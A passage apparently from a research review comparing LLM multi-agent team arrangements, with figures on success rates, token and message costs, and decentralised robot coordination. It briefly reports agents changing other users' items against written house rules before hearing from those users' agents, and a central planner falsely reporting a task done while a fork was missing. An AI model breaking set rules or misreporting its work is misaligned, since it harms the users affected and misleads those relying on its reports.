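Making one agent responsible for the order did not help, but making it read its messages before acting helped a lot. The information it lacked was already on its way, as with the fire engine that moves before it hears what the other has done, so sending more messages would not have solved the problem.

Written rules weren't enough either. Paliskara and colleagues gave the teams house rules, including one against changing another person's items before hearing from that person's agent. The success rate rose to 58% for Opus 5 and 61% for Sonnet 5. But when agents changed another person's items in a way that broke the request, more than 90% of the time they had not yet heard from that person's agent.

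### What coordination costs

Paliskara and colleagues report token totals, not message counts. Their benchmark, MAMUBench, consists of 74 of the scenarios and leaves out the merge queue. Running it once with a messaging team of Opus 5 agents takes about 3.4 billion tokens. Running it with all the arrangements takes about 5.4 billion, which suggests that the messaging team uses more than the others combined. These totals include everything the agents read and write, so most of the tokens may not be messages.

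Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, measured messages more directly. They compared five arrangements of agents on six sets of tasks, such as web research and financial analysis, using nine models from 2025. All the agents in a team worked on the same task for the same user. Multiplying their figures for turns and messages per turn gives the messages per task.

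| Arrangement | Turns per task | Messages per task | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 7.2 | 0 | 46.6% |
| Several agents that don't communicate | 11.4 | 0 | 37.0% |
| Agents that talk to one another | 26.1 | about 11 | 47.7% |
| Agents directed by a coordinator | 27.7 | about 11 | 46.3% |
| Coordinator and contact between agents | 44.3 | about 11 | 45.2% |

Agents that talked to one another took 263% more turns than an agent working alone, and this raised the average success rate by about one percentage point. Having a coordinator direct the other agents took just as many messages in these small teams. The coordinator in *Worse Together* does all the work itself, so it corresponds to the single agent in this table.

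Results varied widely around these averages, depending on the task. In financial analysis, where agents can research separate questions at the same time, teams whose members talked to one another did 74.5% better than a single agent, and teams with a coordinator did 80.8% better. In a planning task where each step depends on the last, every kind of team did 39 to 70% worse than a single agent. Kim and colleagues also report that a single agent had nearly three times as many successes per token as a team whose members talked to one another. That is hard to reconcile with their statement that all the arrangements used the same number of tokens, so the turn counts are the safer measure of the resources used.

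Dividing up the work can itself add a lot of overhead. In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) gave teams of up to five agents 20 small programming tasks. In some teams each agent was assigned its tasks in advance, while in others the agents chose their own.

| | Tasks assigned in advance | Agents choose |
|---|---|---|
| Median speed compared with one agent | 1.36 times | 0.88 times |
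| Median number of failed tests | 4 | 19 |
| Median wait for the slowest agent | 2.64 seconds | 1.42 seconds |

Agents that chose for themselves were typically slower than one agent working alone. They sent more messages, overwrote one another's files and spent rounds discussing what to do next. Their one advantage was that a fast agent could take over work that a slow one hadn't started.

### Where decentralised teams do well

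In two of Kim and colleagues' task sets, agents that talked to one another had the best results of the five arrangements, beating a single agent by 9.2% in web research and 5.6% in office tasks. A team without a central planner can also cope better when the situation keeps changing. *DynaHMRC* (2026) compares a decentralised team of robots with a centrally planned one. The decentralised team used more tokens in total but performed better, because the central planner had too much to keep track of and sometimes acted on old information. In one failed run, the planner reported that everything was done or told the robots to wait while a fork was still missing.

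*Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?* (Sinishaw, Meriaux and Dudek, 2026) makes the strongest case for doing without a coordinator. Two to six simulated robots on a grid must each reach a different goal, and the aim is for the last robot to arrive as early as possible. Every robot's agent knows the whole map. The agents rank the goals and exchange these rankings once, which takes at most 30 messages. If several robots compete for the same goal, each agent separately decides which robot should get it.

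Suppose the first robot is 3 steps from goal G and 5 from goal H, while the second is 4 steps from G and 8 from H. Both prefer G. If the first robot gets G, the group finishes in 8 steps, but if the second gets it, the group finishes in 5. Both agents should therefore name the second robot for G, even though the first then has to walk farther.

With two versions of Google's Gemma 4 model, the agents agreed on the first attempt in 96.6% and 99.0% of conflicts. The last robot arrived after 13.74 and 13.78 steps on average, close to the 13.17 steps needed with the best possible assignment. When a simple rule sent robots to their nearest goals, the last one arrived after 16.11 steps on average.

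These agents all knew the distances and shared one payoff, so they lacked no information and their aims did not conflict. Reasoning identically also helped them because they had to give the same answer, whereas at the two servers it led agents to crowd onto one. Weaker models still had trouble. Two versions of Meta's Llama agreed in only 61% and 71% of conflicts, and their robots took longer than under the nearest-goal rule.
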